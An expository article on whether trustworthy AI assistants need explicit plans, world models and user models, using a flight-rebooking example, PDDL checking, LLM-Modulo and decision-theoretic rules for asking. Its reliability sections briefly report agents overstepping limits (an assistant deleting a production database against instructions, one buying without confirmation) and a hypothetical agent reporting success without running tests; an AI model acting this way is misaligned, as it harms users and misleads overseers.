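# Whether trustworthy AI assistants need explicit plans, world models and user models

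## What an assistant has to know to carry out a task

An AI assistant is software that carries out tasks for a user, such as booking travel, buying goods or deleting old records. It runs on a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and solve problems. Tools connect the language model to other software, so that its output can change a calendar or charge a credit card. The assistant needs correct information about the steps of a task, the facts those steps depend on and what the user wants. Some researchers argue that a trustworthy assistant needs written-out models of the plan, the world and the user, separate from the language model. Others reply that capable language models already contain enough of this information, or that checks and an undo function matter more.

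### A flight to change

A user holds ticket A for a flight on Thursday. Her meeting that day has moved to an earlier hour, flight A now lands too late, and she asks her assistant to change the flight. Flight B leaves at 9:00, lands in time and has one seat left. The assistant has two actions to work with:

| Action | What it requires beforehand | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Book B | Flight B has a free seat | She holds ticket B; flight B has one seat fewer |
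| Cancel A | She holds ticket A | She no longer holds ticket A |

She also has preferences that she did not mention in her message. She cares more about arriving on time than about price, and she does not want to depart before 8:00.

She should book B before cancelling A, so that she briefly holds both tickets and ends up with the right one. Nothing in the table rules out the reverse order, but it would leave her without a ticket between the two steps. If another traveller took the last seat on B in that interval, her booking would fail and she would already have lost ticket A.

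Suppose instead that the assistant has the steps in the right order but an outdated seat count. It looked up flight B at 10:00, the user took forty minutes to answer a question about luggage, and somebody bought the last seat at 10:20. The plan to book B and then cancel A was correct at 10:00, but at 10:40 the booking fails. An assistant that reads the error message can stop before cancelling A, while one that sends both steps as a batch cancels A anyway and leaves the user without a ticket.

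Another flight leaves at 6:00, lands in time, has plenty of seats and costs less than B. An assistant could book it, cancel A and report success without any step failing. The user would still be unhappy, because she does not leave before 8:00. Her request was underspecified, meaning that it left out preferences or limits that the right action depends on.

### The basic terms

The state is the set of facts about the world that matter to the task at a given moment. Here, she holds ticket A, and flight B has one seat. A plan is a sequence of actions meant to lead from the current state to the goal. The table above is an action model, which describes what each action requires beforehand (its preconditions) and what it changes (its effects). A world model combines a representation of the current state with an action model. With it, the assistant can predict, before using any booking site, that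 booking B will leave the flight full. A user model represents what the user wants, knows and permits. Here it would include the 8:00 limit, the fact that she ranks punctuality above price, and whether she lets the assistant spend money without asking again.

Cancelling first is mainly a fault in the plan, the old seat count a fault in the world model, and the 6:00 flight a fault in the user model, but whether a plan is good also depends on what the other models contain. Classical planning, the oldest and simplest branch of the field, assumes that the starting state is known, that actions always have their stated effects and that nobody else is acting. Under those assumptions, cancelling first and booking first both reach the goal, so a classical planner (a search program that finds a plan from a formal description of the state, the actions and the goal) could return either. To rule out cancelling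 first, somebody has to add a condition that she must always hold a ticket, or an action model in which booking can fail.

Terms vary between papers. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses "world model" for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. It uses "action model" for what others call a policy, a rule that maps everything the system has observed so far to its next action.

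Zhu separates the state from the observations, which matters in the flight example because the assistant never sees the seat itself, only a web page about it. The assistant can instead hold a belief state, the set of states it considers possible with a probability for each. Zhu writes this as p(sₜ | hₜ), the probability of state s at time t given the history h of observations and actions up to then. The assistant keeps its belief state current in two steps. The prediction step estimates how the state may have changed since the previous observation, and the update step uses Bayes' rule to reweight each possible state by how well it explains the new observation.

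The following example uses invented numbers. At 10:00 the airline's page shows a free seat, so the probability that the seat is available is 1. Suppose that last seats sell within forty minutes 30 per cent of the time. If the assistant doesn't check again, the prediction step lowers the probability to 0.7 by 10:40. A price-comparison site then still lists the seat. If such sites list every available seat and a fifth of those already sold, the update raises the probability to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 0.92. If the assistant books before it cancels, a failed booking does her no harm, but if it cancels first, she has an 8 per cent chance of being stranded.

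### How a language model acts

A language model by itself only produces text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls, stores its history and enforces limits.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the working cycle of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model answers with a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which may be a report that the work is done or a question.

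In the flight example, the record starts with her request. The model first outputs a call to a search tool, and the harness appends the result, which includes a line showing that flight B has one free seat. On the next pass, the model outputs a call to book B, and the harness appends the airline's confirmation. The model then outputs a call to cancel A before writing to the user.

The model retains nothing between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt to an answer, whose parameters stay the same from one call to the next. Any information the assistant needs about this particular trip therefore has to be in the prompt each time or available through a tool. Bolin adds that in Codex each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, because reusing it saves computation. The line about the free seat therefore stays in the record as it first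 appeared, and if the seat is taken, nothing in the record will show it unless the assistant searches again.

The record can also outgrow the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. Bolin notes that an assistant may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Harnesses therefore use context compaction, which automatically summarises the history when it gets too long. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide from the AI company Anthropic, calls compaction "lossy by design" because it condenses user messages, tool results and even earlier summaries into a new summary. The guide compares it with a lighter method that deletes only old tool results and keeps a note that each call took place, so the assistant can run the call again if it needs the data.

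When the assistant is booking the flight, losing a seat count does little harm, because a new search would give a more accurate one anyway. But if the user mentioned once, two hours ago, that she never leaves before 8:00, and the summary dropped it, the assistant can't recover that by searching airline websites. It would have to find it in notes it had saved, or ask her again.

### Explicit and implicit models

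An explicit model is separate from the language model's weights (the numerical parameters learned in training), and people or programs can read, check and correct it on its own. An implicit model is information about the world or the user encoded in the weights and the network's internal activity. For example, a language model whose training text included many travel stories may well avoid cancelling a booking before securing a replacement, even though that rule is not written down anywhere.

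Plans, world models and user models can be more or less explicit. The least explicit form is a note in the text record, such as "dislikes early flights, B nearly full". The user can read and change the note, but only the language model interprets it, and "early" has no fixed meaning. Codex gives its model a tool for writing and updating a task plan, and He describes a memory tool that lets the model save notes outside the context window. Even the simplest harness puts some information in writing. Bolin reports that Codex inserts a description of its working folder and instructions on when to ask for permission before the user's first message.

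A structured record also gives each fact a named field: earliest departure = 08:00, seats on B = 1, time of reading = 10:00. A few lines of ordinary code can then compare a departure time with the limit, or flag a seat count that is forty minutes old. Anthropic used this kind of structure for long programming jobs. One agent broke a product specification into a task list, and another worked through it feature by feature, leaving artifacts from which the next session could continue.

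The most explicit kind of model is a formal one, which states the preconditions and effects of actions in a notation with exact rules. The standard notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A program can use such a description to simulate any proposed sequence of actions and reject it if it breaks a condition. This allows a language model to propose plans and a planner or checker to verify them. However, someone has to write the description, and a checker with outdated information, such as yesterday's seat count, can approve a plan that will fail.

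A model stored outside the weights is not necessarily explicit. When Codex compacts a conversation, the summary includes an encrypted item that, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding" of the earlier conversation. The item is a separate object, but the user cannot read it to check whether the 8:00 limit was kept, or correct it if it was not.

### What "trustworthy" means

An assistant is trustworthy, in the sense relevant here, if it succeeds consistently, avoids serious unwanted effects, asks when it should, and lets people correct it. An average success rate measures little of this. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. It cites an assistant from the software company Replit that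 deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

If an assistant changes flights correctly nine times in ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance that eight changes in a row all succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend reporting this stricter figure, the share of tasks on which every repeated trial succeeds. They count a trial as a success only if it leaves the right lasting state and has no collateral effects. Consistency has to go together with success, because an assistant that fails every time is also consistent. It gets a perfect score on the measure of consistent outcomes that Rabanser and colleagues use, (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task.

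The severity of errors needs separate treatment. Both papers express risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide an assistant that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remainder. Pan and colleagues want evaluators to look at the whole course of a task as well as its result. In the flight example, an assistant that cancels A first and then happens to get the last seat on B would pass a test of the final state, because its user has the right ticket, even though it risked leaving her with none.

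The definition includes asking because an assistant can err by staying silent. Pan and colleagues consider a system reliable when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or refers the matter to a person. An assistant that asked about every step would save nobody any work, so it should ask when the expected harm from a wrong guess outweighs the inconvenience of the interruption. For correction, their dimensions include recoverability (whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure) and governability (whether they can audit and constrain the system's decisions over time). For the user in the example, this would mean getting her old ticket back where the airline allows it, and finding the entry that caused the mistake so that the assistant does not offer her a 6:00 flight next month.

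### Two claims that are easy to confuse

An assistant's need for this information is hard to dispute, because without some representation of the seats, the effects of cancelling and the 8:00 limit, it can get the flight right only by luck. Most of the disagreement is about the further claim that the information must be held in components separate from the language model.

Zhu gives a formal reason why the further claim does not follow from the first. The joint probability of the next action and the observation that follows it is the product of the probability of the action given the history and the task, which is a policy, and the probability of the observation given that action, which is a world model. A single network trained to predict a record of actions and results learns both. For example, it acts as a policy when it predicts "book B" and as a world model when it predicts "confirmed".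 Zhu concludes that the two capabilities "need not be implemented as separate models". He also warns that a network can predict plausible sequences without accurately predicting what an unfamiliar action will do or what will happen many steps ahead.

Pan and colleagues take the opposite position on permissions. They argue that training may make a model more likely to respect a limit, but that an external mechanism the agent cannot override has to enforce it. The choice also depends on when it is made. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* observes that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, which can become outdated as models improve. Its example is a context reset that engineers added because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its context limit. Better models can remove the need for a component that compensates for a weakness, but not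 for one that lets the user see and change what the assistant has recorded about her.

Evidence that an assistant needs certain information can look like evidence that it needs a separate component to hold that information. If an assistant books a 6:00 flight because nobody told it to avoid departures before 8:00, that shows only that it needed the information, which the user could have typed into the prompt. If the assistant then respects the limit in nineteen bookings out of twenty, a line of code that blocks earlier departures would catch the twentieth, which is an argument for a separate component. A fair test has to give two assistants the same information and let only one of them store it in a separate component.

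## The case for explicit plans and world models

Researchers who want plans and world models kept outside the language model argue that language models cannot plan or keep track of the world reliably. They also argue that a written world model lets people and ordinary programs prove that a plan obeys it, trace a failure to a particular line, and correct that line before the assistant has spent any money, none of which they can do with a language model's weights. The claims about language models are dated, because developers have since released successors to every model the researchers tested, but the claims about written models depend much less on when they were made.

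### Who holds this view

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models can neither plan by themselves nor check their own plans. They describe planning as requiring both knowledge of actions and their effects and the ability to assemble actions into a sequence in which no step interferes with another. They think language models have plenty of this knowledge and that readers mistake it for planning. For example, a model can write a convincing outline for a wedding in which two steps conflict, and the conflict goes unnoticed because nobody carries out the outline line by line.

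Their evidence came from GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and LLaMA-3. They also argued that a system that takes the same time to produce each token (a word or piece of a word) cannot be reasoning in a principled way. That argument is harder to apply to newer models, because developers train them to write out long reasoning before they answer, so they can spend more computation on harder problems.

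A year earlier, Lenat and Marcus (2023) had argued in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that training makes language models' answers plausible but not necessarily correct, and that any trustworthy general AI would have to combine these models with formal reasoning. Doug Lenat founded Cyc, a decades-long project to write common sense down in logic, and Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist. The first of the sixteen abilities they list for a trustworthy system is explanation, meaning the ability to recount every step behind an answer and the source of every fact it used. Their examples of failure came from the 2023 versions of ChatGPT, Bard and GPT-3. In one, ChatGPT wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play and then that there was no way to know whether he dies in it.

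Marcus (2025), in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, defines world models as persistent, stable and updatable representations of some set of entities. His main example is chess. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then tried to make that move in a game. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini also attempted illegal moves in games run by the computer scientist Mathieu Acher. An ordinary chess program stores the board in a data structure that a programmer can identify, and Marcus says nobody can identify anything similar in a language model. The dispute is partly about definitions. Marcus notes that researchers at DeepMind use "world model" for any function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, which doesn't require a lasting record of particular entities.

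Hu and Shu (2023), in *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models*, distinguish the three kinds of model more by role than as separate pieces of software. The language model predicts text, and the world model, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ when an agent takes action a in state s. An agent model contains a world model, a goal, a belief about the current state, and a planning procedure that tries out actions in simulation. Hu and Shu cite simple tasks that GPT-4 failed, and attribute such failures partly to listing actions without working out the state after each one.

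One language model can fill all of these roles. In Reasoning via Planning, a 2023 method that Hu and Shu describe as perhaps the closest to their proposal, the same model suggests an action and then, under a different prompt, predicts the state that would follow. A search algorithm explores both promising and untried sequences of actions. The predicted states are text that a person can read, but the rule that produced them stays in the model's weights. If the model wrongly predicts that a cancelled ticket will remain valid, the plan will rely on that mistake. The proposal therefore supports explicit states more than an independent action model.

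### Checking a plan against a model

The argument from proof starts from the definition of a valid plan. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) defines a plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ as valid if the preconditions of a₁ hold in the starting state, the preconditions of each later action hold in the state that results from the action before it, and the goal is true at the end. A program can test this by applying the actions one at a time. PDDL splits the information the program needs into two files. The domain file lists the kinds of facts and actions, and many tasks can share it. The problem file gives the objects, starting state and goal of one task.

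The flight example is a few lines long without the headers. Flight B has one seat left, so booking it leaves none.

```
; domain file
(:action book
  :parameters (?f)
  :precondition (seat-free ?f)
  :effect (and (holds ?f) (not (seat-free ?f))))
(:action cancel
  :parameters (?f)
  :precondition (holds ?f)
  :effect (not (holds ?f)))

; problem file
(:init (holds A) (seat-free B))
(:goal (and (holds B) (not (holds A))))
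(:constraints (always (or (holds A) (holds B))))
```

A checker that runs both orders through this model gets the following states:

| Point in the plan | Cancel A, then book B | Book B, then cancel A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Holds A | Holds A |
| After the first action | Holds no ticket: plan rejected | Holds A and B |
| After the second action | Not reached | Holds B: plan accepted |

The checker rejects one of the two plans only because the last line of the problem file requires the user to hold at least one of the two tickets at every point. No airline imposes that condition, which expresses her attitude to risk. Some planners cannot handle conditions on the whole course of a plan. For those, the cancel action would instead need a precondition that she holds another ticket.

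The checker proves that the plan is valid relative to the model, so if the seat count is outdated, it can still approve a booking that will fail. The model can limit the damage if the harness updates the facts and repeats the check before every action. After the failed booking, she holds only ticket A, so the check blocks its cancellation because that would leave her with no ticket.

### Finding the faulty line

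Suppose a plan passes the checker but the user is unhappy with the result. An engineer with a log of the model, the actions and the observations can look for the cause in order. If a fact in the starting state was false at the time, such as the free seat on B, the fault is in the starting state. If the starting facts were right but an action did something the model did not predict, the fault is in the model's description of that action's effects. For example, ticket A might be the outbound half of a return booking, and the airline might cancel the return flight too. If everything happened as predicted and the user still objects, as she would to the 6:00 flight, the goal or the constraints were wrong. In each case the engineer can change a particular line, and the change applies to every later plan.

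According to Marcus, an unaided language model has no explicit record of facts that people can inspect and correct. He describes ChatGPT calling the American comedian Harry Shearer British, although the first page of Shearer's Wikipedia entry gives his birthplace. An editor can find and correct such an error in an encyclopedia, but the model's weights contain no entry for Shearer that anyone could open.

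Lenat and Marcus show how fine-grained such a record can be with the question of whether a person who sees his daughter take her first step is smiling. A reasoner like Cyc would reach "yes" through separate written rules: a daughter is one's child, people love their children, a first step is a significant accomplishment, such accomplishments by loved ones make people happy, and happy people smile. Anyone who doubts the answer can ask which rule is wrong and where it came from. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that such rules hold by default but not always, so the result is an argument rather than a proof, and long chains can go wrong. If ten independent rules each hold 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60 per cent.

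Records of the assistant's own actions help in the same way. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes a hypothetical programming agent that repairs a test by changing "<" to "<=". When a different failure appears, the agent edits the file again and restores the original "<". It then reports success without running the test. Each call to the language model could look reasonable by itself, and a final score would show only that the task failed. A running record of the edits would show that the second undid the first.

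### Correcting the model before anything happens

A person can also read a written model in advance. A user who approves plans one by one has to notice the dangerous order each time, even when she is in a hurry. If she approves the rule that she must always hold a ticket, a program can apply it to every later plan. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly have an expert help build the action model once per domain and the user help complete the specification once per problem. They keep people out of the repeated prompting in between, partly because it takes too much time and partly because someone who keeps telling a language model to try again may supply the answer without realising it. This is known as the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner.

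Few travellers could read the PDDL above, but a program can translate it. Cyc already uses templates to turn its logic into English that Lenat and Marcus describe as passable. Omissions are a more serious difficulty, because readers can spot false statements in a model much more easily than they can spot what its author never considered. Every line in the two files is correct, and a careful reader might approve them without noticing that they contain nothing about departures before 8:00.

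### Two ways to divide the work

Kambhampati and colleagues call their design LLM-Modulo. The language model helps the user fill out the request, then proposes a complete plan, such as cancelling A and booking B. A component called a reformulator, often with the help of a language model, converts the plan into the format that the checking programs need. A set of critics then tests the result. Hard critics check matters that have a definite answer, including preconditions, timing and budget. One of them can be VAL, an established program that checks plans against PDDL descriptions. Soft critics judge style or fit with preferences, and may be language models themselves.

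In the flight example, the PDDL critic reports that she holds no ticket after the first step, while a timing critic detects no error. A controller combines the reports into a new prompt. The feedback can be a bare rejection, one error, all the errors, or a suggested repair. The language model then proposes booking B first, the hard critics accept the plan, and the harness can carry it out. If no plan passes, the loop stops after a preset number of rounds.

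The guarantee comes from the hard critics, so it would hold with any language model in the loop, even one that plans badly. In planning terms the design is sound, meaning that any plan it returns is valid according to the critics' models. It may not be complete, because it can find only the plans that the language model proposes. When Kambhampati and colleagues disguised the names of actions and objects in a block-stacking task, the loop solved only about a tenth of the problems, although every plan it returned was valid. They also argue that the critics must be separate programs. Their evidence is specific to GPT-4, which was no better at verifying solutions to a graph-colouring problem than at producing them, and which passed over correct answers and finished with wrong ones when it criticised its own work.

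The alternative is to let a classical planner do the planning and use the language model only to describe the problem. Tantakoun and colleagues give LLM+P (2023) as an example in their survey of about eighty papers and reports on language models that write planning descriptions. In LLM+P, the domain file already exists, and the language model writes the whole problem file from the new request, guided by worked examples from the same domain. In the flight example, the language model would turn "change my flight" and the search results into the starting facts, the goal and the constraint. The planner would then search for a sequence of actions that leads from those facts to the goal within the constraint, and the harness would turn each action into a tool call.

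A mistake in translating the user's request can lead to the wrong plan. If the language model writes the goal as (holds B) and omits (not (holds A)), the planner returns a one-step plan to book B. The plan correctly solves the problem in the file, but the user pays for two tickets. LLM-Modulo has the same problem, because its critics would approve the same plan if they worked from the same goal. Its reformulator can also introduce errors, since a critic may test a slightly different plan from the one the language model proposed.

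Kambhampati and colleagues admit that a planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can solve. They object to pure translation because it limits requests to what the planner's notation can express, and because the planner still faces a difficult search. For example, a user who wants a quiet hotel may have no formal definition of quiet, but a soft critic could still assess the choice. Critics are also easier to combine than planners. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this approach with NASA mission planning, in which human and automated reviewers each check a plan from their own point of view and can at best report "no objection". This gives less assurance than a proof, but it is probably the realistic standard for most travel bookings.

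### What current assistants leave unwritten

Upreti and colleagues divide an agent's world model into seven components. They use the term "world model" broadly, to include the agent itself and the people it deals with. For each component, they describe its status in current systems and a form in which developers could write it out.

| Component | What it contains | Status in current assistants | Explicit form |
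|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Facts about the world | Implicit in the weights, partly unreliable | Knowledge graph |
| Tool or action model | Preconditions, effects and reliability of actions | Descriptions in ordinary language | PDDL specification |
| Environment dynamics | How the environment responds to actions | Based on what tools return | State machine or learned dynamics |
| Self-model | The agent's abilities, limits and uncertainty | Fragmentary, with confidence for single steps | Register of capabilities |
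| Other-agent model | Users, other agents and adversaries | Implicit and partial | Explicit models of those agents |
| Task model | The intended goal as against the literal request | Reconstructed at each call | Maintained goal specification |
| Causal model | Causes and effects, for reasoning about what would have happened otherwise | Largely absent, with an implicit and unstable representation of the problem | Causal graph |

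They describe the whole as implicit and fragmented, but the individual entries vary. They call domain knowledge and the model of other agents implicit, and the causal model only partly implicit, since they consider it largely absent. A person can already read and edit the tool descriptions, as with the notes in an assistant's text record, but no program can check a plan against them. For the flight, the tool model might be a sentence saying that the cancel function cancels a booking. Translating that sentence into PDDL would force somebody to find out whether the return leg stays booked.

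Upreti and colleagues recommend that the language model propose actions, symbolic components verify them, and the agent then update the written model from what it observes. Updating this model matters as much as writing it. They say that current agents sometimes paraphrase a tool result to fit an earlier belief when they should withdraw that belief. They predict that agents with explicit models will score higher on their measures of how an agent behaves over a whole task, but they ran no experiment. The statuses in the table are their own reading of the literature. They accept that a purely neural agent could in principle meet the same standards.

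### The cost of writing the model

The main objection is that somebody has to write all this, and everyday tasks have no complete description. The two files above omit fare rules, luggage, visas, airport closures and the chance that the meeting will be rescheduled again. For almost any real action, the list of conditions that could stop it from working is open-ended, which AI researchers have long called the qualification problem.

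CALO, which the US defence research agency DARPA funded from 2003 to 2008, kept its task manageable by concentrating on office work. More than 300 researchers at 25 institutions worked on it, led by the research institute SRI International. Besides using hand-written knowledge, the program analysed a user's email, appointments and files to build a searchable model of who worked on which project and in what role. Users could also teach it new procedures. Each year evaluators asked it 153 questions, mostly about its user's life, and measured how much of any improvement came from what it had learned by itself. Apple's Siri began as a spin-off from CALO. The project shows that an assistant can learn parts of an explicit model from everyday records, but building one for a single kind of work took a very large team.

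Cyc tried to build a general world model by hand. Its staff read sentences such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", asked what a reader must know to see that "its" refers to the horse, and wrote that knowledge down as logic, for example that animals have heads and barns do not. Lenat and Marcus estimate that the work took four decades and 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of hand-written assertions. Larger teams generally lowered total productivity.

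Speed was also a problem. Cyc's designers wanted a notation that could express almost anything people say, but general reasoning in such a notation is extremely slow. They added more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners, each fast on a narrow kind of question. Their general theorem prover, which they used as a last resort, timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and they switched it off about ten years before the paper. An assistant that handles only bookings can avoid this problem by using a simple notation such as PDDL, but it then can't represent many of the things its user might say.

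Outsiders cannot easily judge how well Cyc worked, because the system is proprietary and the most detailed account comes from its founder. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which continues the programme of Lenat and Marcus, describes Cyc's reception outside the company as lukewarm and suggests that this may be because the system is closed.

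Defenders of explicit models reply, first, that a model can be useful without being complete. Even if the model omits visas, the rule about always holding a ticket prevents the assistant from cancelling one ticket before booking another, as long as the model describes the effects of booking and cancelling correctly. An incomplete model can't guarantee that the trip will succeed, but it can still guarantee that the assistant won't do certain things.

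The other reply is that language models can now draft the descriptions. Kambhampati and colleagues compare the models to the knowledge engineers who used to interview experts. Asking for a whole domain in one query works badly, so LLM+DM, a 2023 method from the same research group, builds it up over many queries and keeps a growing list of the kinds of facts in use. People then review the draft before a planner or checker relies on it. Tantakoun and colleagues also describe COWP, which responds when an unforeseen situation breaks a plan by querying a language model for preconditions and effects missing from the action description. A domain file can therefore start small and be expanded as plans fail, which Cyc's developers could do only by hand.

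Having a language model draft formal descriptions reduces the work of writing them, but does not show that they are true. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to express in Cyc's notation the question whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked nearly right, but it said that the date had touched the object, and it left out "you". GPT-3 is long out of date and newer models may make far fewer such errors, but the example shows why correct-looking syntax is little evidence of correct meaning. A planner would accept a well-formed description of the cancel action that left out the return flight, and every plan it proved from that description would have the same omission.

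The available tests of drafts have a similar gap. Tantakoun and colleagues describe one that checks whether the same action sequences are valid plans in a reconstructed domain and in the original. This test is strict, but it needs a correct original, which a new everyday task doesn't have. Another approach generates several candidate descriptions and measures how closely each matches the instructions in meaning. It can reveal where a draft departs from the instructions, but it can't detect that the instructions were incomplete. Tantakoun and colleagues also observe that current methods for translating tasks rely on users to spell out each relevant fact in detail, which a request like "change my flight" does not do.

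That leaves human review, and the reviewer has to catch missing lines, such as the one about the return flight, as well as wrong ones. If the reviewer misses the omission, the assistant will have a formal proof that the plan is safe even though it includes no way for the user to get home. But somebody can at least find the mistake afterwards and correct it for every later traveller.

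## The case for an explicit model of the user

The two PDDL files for the flight contain no departure limit because the user never mentioned one. Supporters of explicit user models want the assistant to keep a record of what she wants and allows, and how sure it is of each entry. The assistant could then fill in much of what she leaves out and ask about the rest. She could also correct a wrong entry, as an engineer corrects a faulty line in an action model.

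### What a request leaves out

People shorten their requests because they expect the listener to work out the rest. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks, "Can you hold that door?" The sentence doesn't identify the door, but the listener can see which one the speaker is walking towards. In one of the paper's test problems, a person asks a robot for the red key when several keys are red. In another, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, and the robot has to work out how many to bring.

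"Change my flight" leaves just as much open, including which flight to take and how much to pay. A user model that could settle such questions needs five kinds of content:

| Content | Example for the flight |
|---|---|
| Goal | Reach Thursday's meeting on time |
| Standing preferences | No departures before 8:00; punctuality matters more than price |
| Permissions | The assistant may spend up to $200 without asking |
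| Knowledge | She knows the meeting has moved, but not that ticket A is non-refundable |
| Uncertainty | The meeting time is certain, because she gave it today; the 8:00 limit is probable, because the assistant inferred it from earlier bookings |

The goal expires on Thursday, while the preferences may last for years. Her knowledge matters because she might approve a change she would refuse if she knew she would lose the price of ticket A. Permissions need their own entry because an assistant can be almost certain she would like a purchase and still have no authority to make it.

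### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Decision theory offers a rule for when an uncertain assistant should ask. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in her calendar. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something after reading a message. Depending on that probability, LookOut drafted an appointment, asked whether she wanted one, or did nothing.

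Each of the three options has one value if the user has the goal and another if she does not. An option's expected utility is the average of its two values, weighted by the probability of each case. The program chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

For the flight, let p be the probability that she wants a particular rebooking. Suppose that a wanted rebooking is worth 10, an unwanted one costs 40, asking costs 2 and doing nothing is worth 0. These numbers are invented. If the assistant asks, it books only when she says yes, so the expected utilities are:

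- Act: 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40
- Ask: 10p − 2
- Do nothing: 0

The assistant should do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.95, and act when p is above 0.95. If the airline lets her undo the booking, so that an unwanted one loses her only 5, acting is worth 15p − 5 and is the best choice when p is above 0.6.

| p | Act | Ask | Best choice | Act, with undo | Best choice, with undo |
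|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −35 | −1 | Do nothing | −3.5 | Do nothing |
| 0.50 | −15 | 3 | Ask | 2.5 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 5 | 7 | Ask | 8.5 | Act |
| 0.97 | 8.5 | 7.7 | Act | 9.55 | Act |

More generally, let b be the benefit of a wanted action, h the harm of an unwanted one and c the inconvenience of asking. Asking is better than doing nothing when p > c/b, and acting is better than asking when p > 1 − c/h. The second condition doesn't include b because, if she wants the booking, she gets it either way. The threshold for acting without asking therefore depends only on how bad a mistake would be compared with an interruption.

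One request can produce different decisions for different flights. With a complete profile, the assistant might put p at 0.97 for flight B and at 0.1 for the 6:00 flight. If it had no record of her limit but knew that many travellers dislike early departures, it might put the 6:00 flight at 0.6. It would then ask her, and she would say no. Recognising its own uncertainty would protect her almost as well as knowing her limit.

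The value of asking also depends on the world model. With the earlier 30 per cent chance that the last seat sells before she answers, asking is worth only 7p − 2, and the range of p in which the assistant should ask narrows to about 0.29 to 0.88.

Horvitz also lets the values change with the situation. An unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting rises. It falls when she is in a hurry, because failing to take a wanted action then does more harm. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the most relevant week of the calendar and left the rest to the user. A booking assistant could similarly fill in the form for flight B and let her confirm the booking.

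The calculation does not represent permissions separately. If she has forbidden purchases without her approval, the assistant should ask even when p is 0.99, so the harness has to apply that limit before the assistant compares utilities.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Users rarely give the assistant a value for p, but their behaviour provides evidence. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, describe how an observer can work backwards from actions to the goals behind them. Planning starts with a goal and produces actions. Inverse planning uses Bayes' rule to go the other way:

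P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The first factor on the right comes from a model of how people plan. Baker and colleagues assume that people usually choose efficient actions, and a parameter β sets how reliably they choose the best one. The second factor is the probability of the goal before the observer has seen any actions. For example, *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) gives a goal a higher initial probability if it takes less effort to reach.

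Suppose the assistant thinks the user either avoids early departures or cares only about price, and considers the two equally likely. On a previous trip, she chose a later, more expensive flight over an early one. If people who avoid early departures make that choice 90 per cent of the time and people who care only about price make it 20 per cent of the time, the probability that she avoids early departures rises from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. A second choice of the same kind raises it to about 0.95.

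The calculation compares only the hypotheses on the list. She may have chosen both flights because no train reached the airport earlier, and if the list doesn't include trains, the assistant will become confident of the wrong explanation. Its predictions will look good until she moves house and her train options change. Baker and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason. In their example, a woman in the street stops and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or posted a letter and started on her next errand.

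A person's words can narrow down the possible explanations for her actions. CLIPS, a system built by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, assumes that a person has a plan for herself and the robot together and mentions only part of it. For each possible goal, a planner computes what she would do and what she might ask for. A language model then estimates how likely she would be to phrase that request as she did. CLIPS weighs the goals using both her actions and her words, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all of them, so it can help before it is certain of her goal.

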